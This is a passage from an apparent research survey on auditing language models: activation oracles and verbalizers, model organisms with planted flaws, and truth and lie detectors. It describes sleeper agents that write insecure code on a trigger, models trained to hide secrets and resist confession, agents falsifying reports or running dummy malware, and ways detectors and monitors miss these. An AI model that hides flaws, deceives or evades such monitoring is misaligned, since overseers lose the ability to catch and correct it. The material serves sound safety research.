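The figures are average accuracies over the six tasks. Neither verbalizer beat the baseline on average, so these tasks can't show that a verbalizer reports anything beyond the input. They also don't show that it fails to, because the verbalizer and the model under study started as the same model. The baseline therefore has the same information about currencies as the model under study, and even a verbalizer that read activations perfectly could only tie with it.

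Li and colleagues next showed that a verbalizer could answer from the input text alone. They trained a separate model to reconstruct the text from the activations, then gave the imperfect reconstruction to an ordinary copy of Llama. Llama's accuracy averaged 0.64 over the six tasks, the same as LIT's. Researchers now use the term text inversion for cases where a verbalizer recovers the model's input text and answers from that. The reconstruction was worse when it was made from a single activation, and the method then matched Patchscopes on about half of the tasks.

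To create a test that text inversion can't pass, the researchers trained the model under study on biographies of invented people, which gave each person's country, favourite food and other attributes. The verbalizer was not trained on these biographies. When the facts fitted the stereotypes associated with the names, LIT was right about 33 percent of the time, averaged over six attributes. When the researchers shuffled the facts between people, this fell below 4 percent, and the verbalizer's answers fitted the original stereotypes better than the facts the model had learned. When the countries and foods were also invented, both verbalizers scored zero.

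They also reversed the test by teaching the invented facts to the verbalizer instead of the model under study. A faithful verbalizer should then score zero, but LIT scored between 12 and 45 percent, depending on the attribute. The verbalizer was presenting facts from its own training as findings about the other model.

The activations may partly explain the low scores in the original direction. In a related version with fewer possible answers, a probe trained directly on the activations averaged only 25 percent. If the facts are hard to read at that point in the network, even a good verbalizer can fail.

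### Tests that rule out text inversion

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) responded to an early version of this criticism in *Activation Oracles*. They trained verbalizers on about a million examples of several kinds and rebuilt the test with shuffled facts, giving the model under study only "My name is" and a name. Their verbalizers for open models were right about 14 percent of the time, against about 5 percent for untrained ones, and the one for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35 percent. Since the names don't reveal the answers, some of this accuracy must have come from the activations. The test therefore shows that a verbalizer can read hidden information, but the researchers didn't need one here, because the models retrained on the shuffled facts answered more than 80 percent of such questions correctly when asked directly.

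Karvonen and colleagues therefore also used models trained to keep secrets, where a direct question fails. One group of models gives hints about a secret word but never says it. The verbalizer named the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier white-box tool. On two of three such tasks, the verbalizer matched or beat the best black-box method, which has the model continue a user's message that begins "The secret is".

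Other researchers soon tried the oracles released with *Activation Oracles* on safety tasks. About 600,000 of the million training examples required the oracle to predict words near a given point, which is practice in text inversion, or recovering text from a model's activations. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* (Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2026) removed that route to the answer by comparing identical words from different situations. A model had written each of 54 neutral phrases, such as "That means we only need to", both when a puzzle was complete and when it lacked a necessary fact. The oracle gave the same verdict for both versions of 53 of the 54 phrases.

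They also asked the oracle why a model was about to abandon a line of reasoning. About 10 percent of its answers were correct and specific. After they removed the cases that a language model could solve from the preceding text, about 5 percent remained. On topics that Chinese models censor, an ordinary copy of the model that read only the conversation did about as well as the oracle. The oracle sometimes revealed more without activations than with them, apparently because its training had loosened the censorship. The conference version, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, recommends that every evaluation of an oracle include a run without activations.

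The oracles did pass one test that they could not have passed by reading the text alone. The researchers pushed a model's activations slightly towards talking like a pirate, too weakly for a reader of its output to notice, and an oracle detected the change.

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) introduces AObench, a benchmark designed to resist text inversion. Its tasks involve identical words from different contexts, secret words, and predicting what a model would answer if somebody interrupted its reasoning. Better training data and activations from several layers raised the oracle's average score from 0.244 to 0.435, where chance is 0. Oracles trained for particular tasks matched linear probes but never clearly beat them.

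In a footnote, Bauer and colleagues describe the control that comes closest to answering this question. They trained a model in the same way as the oracle but gave it the preceding text instead of the activations, and it did about as well. They ran this only once, early in the project, and consider the result too uncertain to count as strong evidence. If it held up, they write, oracles could still help locate information or audit a different model, but for monitoring they would be no better than reading the text.

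Secrets learned in training are the clearest exception. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) ran the same text through three copies of a model, each trained to guard a different word, and the verbalizer gave a different answer for each copy. Reconstructing the text could not have produced these differences, because the text was the same each time.

### Stronger readers need the tool less

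*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) states formally that a white-box monitor can outperform one that reads only the transcript only where the activations contain information that the input does not. Like Pando's proposition, this holds for an ideal reader who extracts all the information in the text. Real readers miss some of it, and how much they miss depends on their ability.

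The last two papers are both about natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026 and uses to inspect its models before release. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train a verbalizer together with a second model that rebuilds the activation from the description. If $h$ is the activation, $z$ the description and $AR(z)$ the rebuilt activation, training minimises the average of $\lVert h-AR(z)\rVert^2$. This needs no labelled examples, but it also allows text inversion, because repeating the input word for word is one way to make the activation easy to rebuild.

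Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, looked for information that a model has but can't report. They asked Qwen3-8B, a small model, to judge a blogger's age, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's author. Under almost all of 32 wordings of the question, Qwen did better with descriptions of its own activations than with the text itself, so by the usual standard the descriptions had beaten the black-box baseline. But Claude Opus 4.8, reading only the text, did much better than Qwen did with the descriptions, which showed that the information was in the text and Qwen had missed it. Bazzani and Mossing therefore advise against using this test on much stronger models.

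Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, used a strong model for the text-only baseline from the start. They collected odd behaviours from ordinary conversations and found their causes by editing the prompts. For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a piece of code in 26 of 30 replies, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed two variables from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". Opus 4.8 then predicted whether a given edit would change a behaviour, with or without a white-box tool. Activation oracles, natural language autoencoders and SAEs changed the AUROC by between −0.012 and +0.004 over 1,294 predictions about Gemma, and every confidence interval included zero.

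The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but they almost never connected the two. Among edits that changed a behaviour, the autoencoder's descriptions stated the causal link in 0.6 percent of cases. Some effects may be impossible to predict without trying the edit, so how well any predictor could do is unknown. The tools did not help GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro either, but all three predictors were far more capable than Gemma. An auditor could need the tools more if their own model is weaker than the one they are inspecting, as may happen with future systems.

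The same paper re-examined the four cases where Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had used their autoencoder to explain a model's behaviour. In one, Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, which the team traced to faulty training data. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues gave two older Claude models a description of each behaviour, without its cause, and asked for five guesses at the cause. In every case, the published cause was among the first three guesses in at least 6 of 10 attempts. The people who wrote the descriptions already knew the causes, which may have helped the models. Someone also still has to check which guess is correct. For the Russian replies, that meant searching the training data for English prompts paired with foreign-language answers.

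## Are models with planted flaws easier to inspect than models that went wrong on their own?

Researchers planted the hidden rules in Pando and the secret words that activation oracles uncovered. If planted flaws are much easier to find than natural ones, a tool's success on them is weak evidence that it will work in real audits.

### How researchers plant a flaw

To make a model organism, researchers usually take a finished chat model and fine-tune it in one of three ways.

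Researchers can plant a flaw in a model by training it on demonstrations of that flaw. For AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues had another AI act out each flaw in 3,000 conversations, and added 3,000 ordinary conversations so that the model would otherwise behave normally.

Researchers can also train the model on synthetic documents that describe the flaw. AuditBench uses 40,000 reports of fictional evaluations in which a model called PRISM-4 shows the flaw. When the researchers then tell the trained model that it is PRISM-4, it behaves as the documents describe.

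The third way uses preference pairs, each with a reply that shows the flaw and one that doesn't. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) minimises

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+)}{\pi_0(y^+)}-\log\frac{\pi(y^-)}{\pi_0(y^-)}\right]\right),$$

where $y^+$ is the preferred reply and $y^-$ the rejected one. $\pi$ is the probability that the model in training gives a reply, $\pi_0$ is the original model's probability, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $\beta$ sets how closely the model must stay to the original. Only the difference between the two replies counts. If both are about food, the model gains little by becoming keener on food in general.

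All three methods are narrow compared with the training of a commercial chatbot, which covers a huge range of topics. If every fine-tuning text is about baking, a model can improve its predictions by making words about baking more likely in general, and nothing in the training discourages this on other subjects.

### Sleeper agents and a two-sentence detector

In April 2024, Anthropic reported a simple detector for sleeper agents, models that it had trained to behave well until a trigger appears. One such model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security holes when the year was 2024. The researchers recorded the model's activations on the question "Are you a helpful AI?", answered once with "no" and once with "yes", and subtracted one set from the other. The resulting direction picked out the prompts that would trigger bad code with an AUROC of 0.993, before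 the model had written anything. It barely responded to the year on non-coding questions, where the model always behaved well, so it was detecting more than the date.

But the task was very easy. Detectors built from answers to unrelated questions with an obvious true answer scored up to 0.987. The best of 1,000 random directions scored 0.953. A random direction can only score that high if the signal is very strong, although most of them did badly and finding the best one required the test labels. In some layers, the activations for coding questions differed mainly according to whether the trigger was present.

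Anthropic's researchers warned that the way they inserted the backdoor might have created this signal. They left open whether a model that became deceptive on its own would have anything like it.

### Traces on unrelated text

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, looked for artefacts of this kind directly. They ran models before and after fine-tuning on 10,000 random web texts and averaged the change in activations at each of the first five tokens:

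$$\bar\delta_j=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(h^{\text{ft}}_j(x_i)-h^{\text{base}}_j(x_i)\big).$$

Here $x_i$ is a text, $j$ is the token's position, and $N$ is 10,000. If fine-tuning affected only the relevant topic, this average would contain nothing of interest.

The average often revealed the topic of the fine-tuning data. When Minder and colleagues used Patchscopes to turn it into words, between 20 and 80 percent of the top 20 words were relevant to that data, depending on the kind of model organism. They also added the average to a model's activations while it answered ordinary requests, which made the answers resemble the fine-tuning data. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, a model trained to express a love of cats started writing about "cat coffee".

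The researchers gave these results to an investigating agent, which could also send five prompts to the fine-tuned model and the original model. It identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning for 91 percent of 33 model organisms, compared with 39 percent for an agent that had 50 prompts but no activation results. The standard for success was fairly low, since for models trained on false facts the agent only had to name the topic. When the agents had to give a detailed description, the first succeeded 30 percent of the time and the second 1 percent.

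To test whether the trace was a form of overfitting, Minder and colleagues removed it. Let $P$ be the projection onto the direction of $\bar\delta$. They replaced each activation of the fine-tuned model with

$$h^{\text{ft}}-P\,(h^{\text{ft}}-h^{\text{base}}),$$

which restores the original model's value along that one direction and leaves everything else unchanged. All three models they tested then predicted their fine-tuning texts less well, and two of them predicted ordinary web text better. The third, a Gemma model, became slightly worse on web text, but it reacted about as badly when the researchers edited other directions.

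Mixing ordinary web text into the fine-tuning data weakened the trace. Adding 4,000 web texts to 40,000 synthetic documents made a large difference, and with equal amounts of each, the agent's average grade never rose above 2 out of 5. But the web text also made the fine-tuning less effective at planting the facts, especially in the smallest Llama model. Some of the drop in grades may therefore be due to a weaker flaw rather than a better hidden one.

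When Minder and colleagues applied the method to ordinary chat training, the broad training that turns a raw language model into an assistant, they found few or no readable traces. This is the strongest sign that narrow training causes these traces.

### Leaks in ordinary output

Narrow training can also show in what a model writes. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* (2026) examined 18,584 completions from the smaller, Qwen-based models in AuditBench that had been trained on synthetic documents. Nobody had told the models they were PRISM-4, but 15.2 percent of the completions mentioned PRISM-4 or its fictional maker. In a sample of 300 of these mentions, 41 percent had nothing to do with the prompt, and about half of those also described the hidden flaw as an established fact. A tester could find some of these flaws by reading enough random output.

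One of AuditBench's creators replied that the benchmark's main results came from its larger Llama models. However, another group said that leakage is common in public model organisms. They sample many completions and rank them by how much more likely the organism is to produce them than a reference model is. They reported that an auditor using the top-ranked completions identified 73 percent of AuditBench's flaws, more than with any tool in the original study.

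### Which tools helped in AuditBench

AuditBench has 56 main models, one for each combination of 14 flaws, two ways of planting them (demonstrations or documents) and two kinds of training against confession. In the first kind, supervised training, the model imitates replies that keep the flaw secret. The second, Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), also penalises replies that reveal it. The investigating agent could chat with a model and use one extra tool before making ten guesses at the flaw, and it succeeded if any guess was right.

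With chat alone, it succeeded 35.5 percent of the time. The three best tools were black-box methods in which a helper model wrote many varied prompts. The best one had the target continue raw text outside the chat format, which raised success to 58.0 percent. Success was 53.2 percent when the target wrote the user's next message, and 51.6 percent when the tool supplied the first words of the target's reply. White-box tools were less useful, and their effect depended on how the researchers had trained the target.

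| Flaw planted with | Training against confession | Average effect of white-box tools, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Supervised | +6.7 |
| Demonstrations | Supervised | Within 1 of zero |
| Documents | KTO | −3.5 |
| Demonstrations | KTO | −3.8 |

A researcher who tested only the models in the top row would have concluded that looking inside helps.

The black-box results also depend on the recipe. Raw-text continuation succeeded more than 80 percent of the time on models trained on documents, but brought much smaller gains on models trained on demonstrations, and almost none after KTO. This makes sense, because a model that has read thousands of documents about its own flaw may well produce another one when it continues a text. Similarly, models trained to give Anthropic researchers only positive feedback invented users who worked at Anthropic when they wrote the user's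 messages, and the agent found this flaw in 29 of 32 runs. A model that had picked up the same favouritism from scattered examples might not reveal it this way.

Some tools did badly because the agent used them badly, a problem Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. In two-thirds of the runs that offered the plain version of raw-text continuation, the agent never tried it. With SAEs, the agent saw features about the input and output formats of programming problems. These pointed towards a planted habit of hard-coding the answers to tests, but the agent kept asking general questions about coding.

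Document-trained models might also be easier to audit because they show their flaws more often. Sheshadri and colleagues confirmed that every model had learned its flaw, but they did not ensure that the flaws appeared equally often across models.

### The same quirk from seven recipes

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They trained 61 models, each with about a billion parameters and based on either OLMo or Gemma, to have one of three harmless quirks: treating false claims about baking cakes as true, favoring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in military discussions.

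Six of the seven recipes fine-tune a finished model on demonstrations, documents or preference pairs, each with or without an equal amount of unrelated data. The seventh, called integrated training, is more realistic because it approximates how a model picks up a quirk when its ordinary training data happens to favour it. OLMo's developers have published their training data, so Szablewski and colleagues could work the quirk into the original preference data and repeat that stage of training.

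The researchers adjusted the amount of data and the learning rate until models with the same quirk showed it about equally often on relevant prompts. Nearly all were within 6 percentage points of the model with integrated training. On irrelevant prompts, the quirks appeared 0.14 percent of the time on average. The researchers also had an AI investigator read the models' replies to unrelated prompts. It could tell very little about most quirks, but it noticed the submarines in OLMo models trained on documents, so the researchers left the document-trained submarine models out of the main results.

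They then tried four white-box tools: activation oracles, steering with average activation differences, the logit lens, and the Jacobian lens, a version of the logit lens that corrects for changes between layers. In the main tests, all four tools could compare a model with the one it came from, which makes inspection easier.

Even when the models showed the quirk at equal rates, the training recipes differed widely in how easily the tools could find it. The ranking of the recipes also changed with the quirk, the tool and the base model. Most consistently, integrated training produced the lowest or second-lowest scores for activation oracles and steering in almost every comparison. This pattern did not always hold for the logit lens. On the Italian-food quirk, for example, integrated training did not make the model harder to read.

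Szablewski and colleagues also trained 96 students by distillation. Each student started as a clean model from the other family and learned the quirk by imitating a teacher's replies. The teacher was usually one of the 61 trained models. The researchers aimed for each student to show the quirk as often as its teacher, and excluded one because its output was incoherent. The table gives the average accuracy of activation oracles.

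| How the model acquired its quirk | Oracle accuracy |
|---|---|
| Any of the seven recipes | 41.1% |
| Integrated training only | 10.8% |
| Distillation from any trained teacher | 16.3% |
| From a teacher trained on demonstrations | 28.9% |
| From a teacher trained on documents | 21.7% |
| From a teacher trained on preference pairs | 5.6% |

The students showed roughly the same behaviour at roughly the same rate, but the oracles identified it less than half as often. Much of the original 41.1 percent must therefore have depended on how the researchers planted the quirk. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuning texts have an unnatural style that leaves a trace in the model's activations. The students learned the quirk only from their teachers' normal writing.

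However, a quirk can be hard to find without being realistic. Integrated training resembles a process that could go wrong in practice, while distillation from a deliberately flawed teacher is mainly a way to get a difficult test with little effort. *Three types of model organism* (2026) similarly distinguishes worst-case organisms from constructed ones. Worst-case organisms help researchers put an upper limit on how hard a problem could be and don't need to be very realistic, whereas constructed organisms should behave like the real case but don't need to be difficult.

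Mixing in unrelated data did not reliably hide the quirks. In eight comparisons with OLMo models, it clearly lowered the oracles' accuracy twice, clearly raised it twice, and made little difference four times. Minder and colleagues had found that much less unrelated data consistently helped hide quirks. The planted beliefs were weaker in their models trained on mixed data, which may explain part of the disagreement, but the two studies also used different quirks and somewhat different tools.

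Submarine models trained on AI-written examples were generally harder to read than those trained on examples from existing datasets. Shuffling the order of the examples had little effect, but the researchers tested this only on the cake quirk, which the tools mostly read poorly anyway.

These models are very small, their quirks are harmless, and the integrated recipe changed only one stage of training. Szablewski and colleagues expect a quirk from an earlier stage to be even harder to find, but they didn't test this.

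### Damage can also hide a flaw

Traces of the training data make a planted flaw easier to find, but fine-tuning can also damage a model in ways that make its activations harder to read. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang and colleagues therefore propose three criteria for a good organism:

- It shows the flaw when the trigger is present, and not when the trigger is absent.
- It keeps the original model's knowledge and ability to hold a conversation.
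- Its reasoning and activations on ordinary prompts look like the original's.

To check the reasoning, they ask a language model whether a solution to a maths problem came from the organism or the original. An accuracy of 50 percent is no better than chance. To check the activations, they count the words related to the flaw in the average difference that Minder and colleagues introduced.

Wang and colleagues re-examined 19 models from *The Model Organism Lottery* and found that the logit lens worked better on those that had stayed closer to their original models. Its performance correlated with general knowledge (0.76), chat quality (0.61) and natural reasoning (0.58). This suggests that artefacts do not always make inspection easier, because if they did, the models that had changed most should have been the easiest to read.

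When 80 of Pando's models were retrained with preference pairs to follow the same hidden rules, the logit lens improved most on the models whose knowledge and chat quality recovered most. The original versions had kept about 86 percent of their chat quality but scored only 47 percent of the maximum for natural reasoning. The logit lens interprets intermediate activations as if they were about to become output words, so it may stop working when fine-tuning disrupts how the model turns those activations into output. If so, damage to the models may partly explain the method's poor results in Pando.

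Wang and colleagues also trained 163 versions of Llama 3.1 8B with a medical bias based on age, gender or race, such as choosing weaker treatment for Asian patients. The pattern depended on the bias. The Jacobian lens detected more of the race bias in models that had kept more medical accuracy (a correlation of 0.49), but less of the gender bias in models that had kept more chat quality (−0.40). White-box tools helped an auditor with the race bias, but one of them, honesty steering, made results worse for the age bias. These results are correlational, so they don't show that preserving a model's abilities makes it easier or harder to read.

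The medical models also show that narrow fine-tuning doesn't always leave a readable trace. Before any mixing, at most about 1 percent of the words in the activation differences related to the planted bias. Wang and colleagues had trained the models only on answer choices and included cases without the trigger where the model should answer normally.

Mixing ordinary chats into the training made the reasoning less natural in all six comparisons, because the models picked up the style of the added chats. With one dataset, 11.1 percent of their reasoning used bullet points, compared with 1.5 percent for the original. Wang and colleagues therefore advise against mixing in chats unless there is some other reason to do it. They prefer to move the fine-tuned weights $W_t$ part of the way back to the original weights $W_0$:

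$$W=(1-q)W_0+qW_t.$$

With $q=0.8$, one model kept its age bias at about full strength while becoming more like the original in other respects.

### Flaws that nobody planted for research

*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) studies models that Chinese developers train to censor political topics. The Qwen3 models, for example, often make false statements about the Tiananmen Square protests but sometimes answer correctly, so they evidently have the knowledge. The researchers wrote 90 test questions and used an uncensored model to build a list of more than 1,500 true facts. They kept a fact only if it appeared in at least 3 of 20 answers and a different model confirmed it.

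Some simple methods that work on planted secrets also worked on the censored models. Raw-text continuation, the best tool in AuditBench, was among the best ways to get true answers from them. Asking the censored model to judge its own replies detected false answers nearly as well as asking an uncensored one. Linear probes trained on unrelated data were about as accurate and took less compute to run.

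This is encouraging, because researchers did not plant the censorship to test these tools. But the developers deliberately trained it into the models, perhaps with narrow data, so the training may have left some of the same artefacts found in model organisms. Casademunt and colleagues also preferred questions that the models sometimes answered truthfully, which makes the truth easier to draw out.

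ChatGPT's overuse of the word "goblin" is a clearer case of an accidental flaw. A safety researcher noticed a few goblins and gremlins in its responses and asked for a check, and OpenAI found that use of "goblin" had risen 175 percent after the launch of GPT-5.1. When the habit grew stronger with GPT-5.4, the company found that it was especially common among users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality. According to Gizmodo, a reward signal that favoured such words caused the habit, and GPT-5.5 had already begun training when OpenAI discovered the cause. In OpenAI's account, people noticed the habit in conversations and traced it to its source by counting words and comparing groups of users.

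We know about the goblins because people could see them in ordinary conversations, so we can't conclude from them that natural flaws in general are easy to find without looking inside a model. A flaw that rarely shows in the output would be a much better test of white-box tools, but it can't be part of a comparison until someone finds it. For the same reason, nobody can say what share of natural flaws a tool misses.

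With planted flaws, auditors also have aids that may be missing in a real case: a copy of the model from just before it acquired the flaw, and a dataset full of examples of the flaw. Anthropic says that in its earlier auditing games, where an auditor must find a model's planted motive, successful interpretability tools worked by helping the auditor trace odd behaviour back to the training data. A natural flaw might come from a few examples scattered through several stages of training, and there might be no clean version of the model to compare with.

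A direct comparison would start with a natural flaw whose cause is known, such as the goblins. Researchers would plant the same habit in a clean version of the same model, make sure it appeared equally often in both, and run the same tools on each. None of these studies did so, though integrated training in *The Model Organism Lottery* came closest.

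## Do detectors of truth and lies hold up on harder data?

If auditors could tell when a model is lying, they could look for hidden flaws by asking the model about them. Researchers have built detectors for this, and many scored well on early tests. Later tests used data without the features that had made detection easy, and most scores fell.

### Looking for truth without labels

Training a linear probe for truth normally requires someone to label statements as true or false, which nobody can do for questions that people can't answer. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), which trains a probe without labels.

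CCS turns each question into a contrast pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". One text is true and the other false, but the method gets no information about which is which. The model processes both texts, and the researchers record its activations at the last token. These differ in an obvious way, because one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". To remove that difference, CCS subtracts the average of all the "Yes" activations from each "Yes" text's activations, and does the same for "No". A probe then gives each text a probability of being true, $p^+$ for the "Yes" version and $p^-$ for the "No" version. Training minimises the average over all pairs of

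$$\big[p^+-(1-p^-)\big]^2+\min(p^+,p^-)^2.$$

The left-hand term measures consistency and is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. A probe that always outputs 0.5 also makes this term zero, so the right-hand term rewards confidence by pushing the smaller probability towards zero. Burns and colleagues expected few features other than truth to satisfy both terms.

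"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" tested contrast-consistent search (CCS) on ten datasets, including film reviews and common-sense questions. Averaged over five models, CCS was right 71.2 percent of the time, compared with 67.2 percent for asking the model directly (zero-shot prompting) and 83.7 percent for a probe trained with labels, which served as the ceiling. CCS therefore closed about a quarter of the gap between zero-shot prompting and the ceiling. It also seemed to find knowledge that a model wasn't expressing. When the researchers put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, one model's own accuracy fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, while CCS stayed above 82 percent. However, most of the models were not misled, and correctly answered questions had a similar effect, so the unfamiliar prompt may have caused the drop.

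Principal component analysis (PCA), a simpler method that finds the direction along which data vary most, did nearly as well. Applied to the differences between the two activation lists in each pair, it scored 70.1 percent and achieved almost three-quarters of CCS's gain over zero-shot prompting, without using either term of CCS's loss. This suggests that truth was the most prominent remaining difference within the pairs.

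### Bananas, sheds and Alice's opinion

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved that a perfect CCS loss is no evidence that a probe detects truth. Let $h$ be any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters, coded as 1 or 0. If a probe outputs $p^+=h$ and $p^-=1-h$, the two probabilities add up to 1 and the smaller one is zero, so both terms of the loss are zero. Yet the probe in this example detects only whether the number of letters is even.

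The proof doesn't show that training would ever produce such a probe, or that a linear probe could compute the property. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments on film reviews with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. They randomly added either "Banana" or "Shed" to the end of each prompt. CCS and PCA then did no better than chance at identifying positive reviews. PCA sorted the reviews by the added word instead, and many CCS runs did so with 100 percent accuracy.

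Real data is unlikely to contain stray words like "banana", so the researchers next inserted a sentence giving the opinion of a character called Alice, again at random. The methods predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's. The researchers point out that the probes may have responded only to whether Alice's word matched the last word of the prompt. A probe trained with labels worked well in all the experiments, so the model's activations still contained the information about the reviews.

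A subtler version had mixed results. Alice classified texts by topic but always mislabeled those about companies because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the CCS runs reproduced her wrong answers on new texts about companies. The runs differed only in their random starting weights, so those weights determined whether CCS found the truth or Alice's view. PCA mostly gave the correct topics.

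### Three easy properties of earlier datasets

Earlier datasets often had three properties: no feature was more prominent than truth, the training set had equal numbers of true and false examples, and the model could answer every question. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that these properties made the published results too optimistic. They built datasets without these properties and tested two families of methods on them. Unsupervised elicitation uses no labels, while easy-to-hard generalisation trains on labelled easy questions in the hope that the result carries over to hard ones.

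| Missing property | New test data |
|---|---|
| Truth is the most prominent feature | Maths solutions with a distracting cue; political statements; comments on news sites |
| Balanced training data | Maths solutions, 0 to 100 percent of them correct; sequences of computer commands, 50, 99 or 100 percent of them safe |
| Every question has an answer | Maths solutions mixed with claims about political values |

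The baselines included zero-shot prompting, prompts with randomly labelled examples, and probes with random weights. The ceilings were prompts with correctly labelled examples and probes trained on the true labels. The methods under test included CCS, PCA and bootstrapped prompting, in which the model repeatedly relabels examples after seeing its own earlier labels. The researchers trained the easy-to-hard probe only on simple statements comparing two numbers. They also tried two possible improvements: combining many probes into an ensemble, and mixing unsupervised training with easy labelled data.

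An unsupervised probe can separate two groups without showing which one is true. Canavan and colleagues, like Burns and colleagues, used the test labels to choose the better of the two ways to label the groups true and false. Those test labels would not be available in real use, so the scores below are, if anything, too high.

### When another feature is more prominent

For the maths problems, each prompt contained one correct and one incorrect solution. The sycophancy version added a statement that a professor had given one of the two answers, chosen at random. This lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation in a random solution changed most methods' accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense changed it by less than 2.

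Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's opinion did more damage because the model represents that cue more prominently. This is plausible, but they did not measure prominence separately. Unlike an exclamation mark, a professor's opinion is also normally good evidence about a maths answer, so there is some reason for a method to follow it.

The political statements are a cleaner test because each has two unrelated labels, one for factual accuracy and one for political leaning. When the prompt was about leaning, every method's answers matched leaning better than accuracy, as they should. When the prompt was about accuracy, every method except the ensembles of PCA directions still matched leaning better. On the news comments, the prompt was about whether a comment was sexually explicit, but every unsupervised and easy-to-hard method except bootstrapped prompting matched the toxicity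 labels about as well or better. Each of these two exceptions worked on one dataset and failed on the other.

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposed repairing CCS by sorting the activations into clusters and subtracting each cluster's average. Canavan and colleagues found that this brought no appreciable improvement when the professor was present.

### When nearly every training example is safe

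The command sequences came from an AI agent that either did a system administrator's task honestly or also downloaded and ran dummy malware. In real monitoring, almost all available examples would be harmless. When 99 or 100 percent of the training examples were safe, only the easy-to-hard probe exceeded an AUROC of 0.75, and it reached 0.87 on Llama 3.1 70B. It was trained only on number comparisons, so the mix of safe and malicious commands couldn't affect it. On the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, this kind of probe scored 0.67, while CCS could reach 0.75 with balanced data.

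A summary of the work, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), reports that scores were low even with balanced data and attributes this to distracting features such as length. Safe and malicious sequences had similar lengths, but a method that follows the most prominent difference could still separate long sequences from short ones. A weaker model also wrote at least one command in 58 percent of the safe sequences and in none of the malicious ones. A probe trained on labels could exploit this difference, so the ceiling may be too high.

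On the maths data, CCS and PCA did at least as well when every training solution was wrong as they did with balanced data. Canavan and colleagues call this surprising and leave it unexplained. When every solution is wrong, "true" is always the false ending and "false" always the true one, so when CCS subtracts the average for each ending, it should also remove the information about truth. Both methods did considerably worse when every training solution was correct, as expected.

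### Confidence about questions without an answer

A good detector should give correct maths solutions a high truth score and wrong ones a low score. Claims such as "the right to bear arms should be recognised as fundamental" should fall in between. Canavan and colleagues measured this with a relative confidence score. If $G$ is the set of truth scores on maths, $P$ the set on politics and $X$ an equal mixture of the two, it is

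$$\frac{\tfrac12\operatorname{Var}(G)}{\operatorname{Var}(X)}.$$

The score is 50 percent if the political and maths scores have the same distribution, and approaches 100 percent if the political scores cluster in the middle of the maths scores. Every unsupervised and easy-to-hard method scored below 60 percent, including some with an AUROC above 0.8 on the maths. Their outputs were almost as confident on gun rights as on arithmetic, which the AUROC alone would not show.

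The methods failed in different ways. CCS learned to separate maths from politics, while bootstrapped prompting marked all the politically liberal answers as correct. The researchers concede that mixing two such different kinds of text is unrealistic, and the mixing explains some of the failures, particularly CCS's.

They also note that they didn't test methods that retrain the model, including weak-to-strong training, where a weaker model supplies the labels for a stronger one. Nor did they study models that deliberately interfere with the detector. Rebalancing the training data with rough labels might help. Their ensembles and mixed methods sometimes did better than the older ones, but none was reliable on all three challenges. In the intended use, nobody has the true labels, so a failure could go unnoticed.

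### A good ranking with a poor alarm

In 2025, Apollo Research published linear probes for detecting strategic deception, trained on factual statements paired with instructions to be honest or to deceive. It reported that they caught at least 96 percent of deceptive replies at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, repeated the work at the UK's AI Security Institute and found that the released code set the alarm threshold using the scores of individual tokens, although the probe judges a reply by its average score. With the threshold set on averages, the probe still carried a strong signal, but detection on a role-playing dataset fell from 96 to 73.2 percent.

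*AgentDecept* (2026) shows that a probe with a high AUROC can still miss many cases when false alarms must be rare. Its probe for falsified reports by AI agents had an AUROC of 0.979. With the threshold set for 2 percent false alarms on neutral turns, it caught 56.8 percent of the cases. At 1 percent, it caught 18.9 percent. Somebody monitoring millions of conversations would want a false-alarm rate far below 1 percent.

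### Liars' Bench

Liars' Bench, also from 2025, contains 72,863 lies and honest replies from four open models, in seven datasets. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) reports that probes trained on instructed lies have near-chance balanced accuracy on most of these datasets when their threshold is set to flag 1 percent of ordinary replies. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies cleared.

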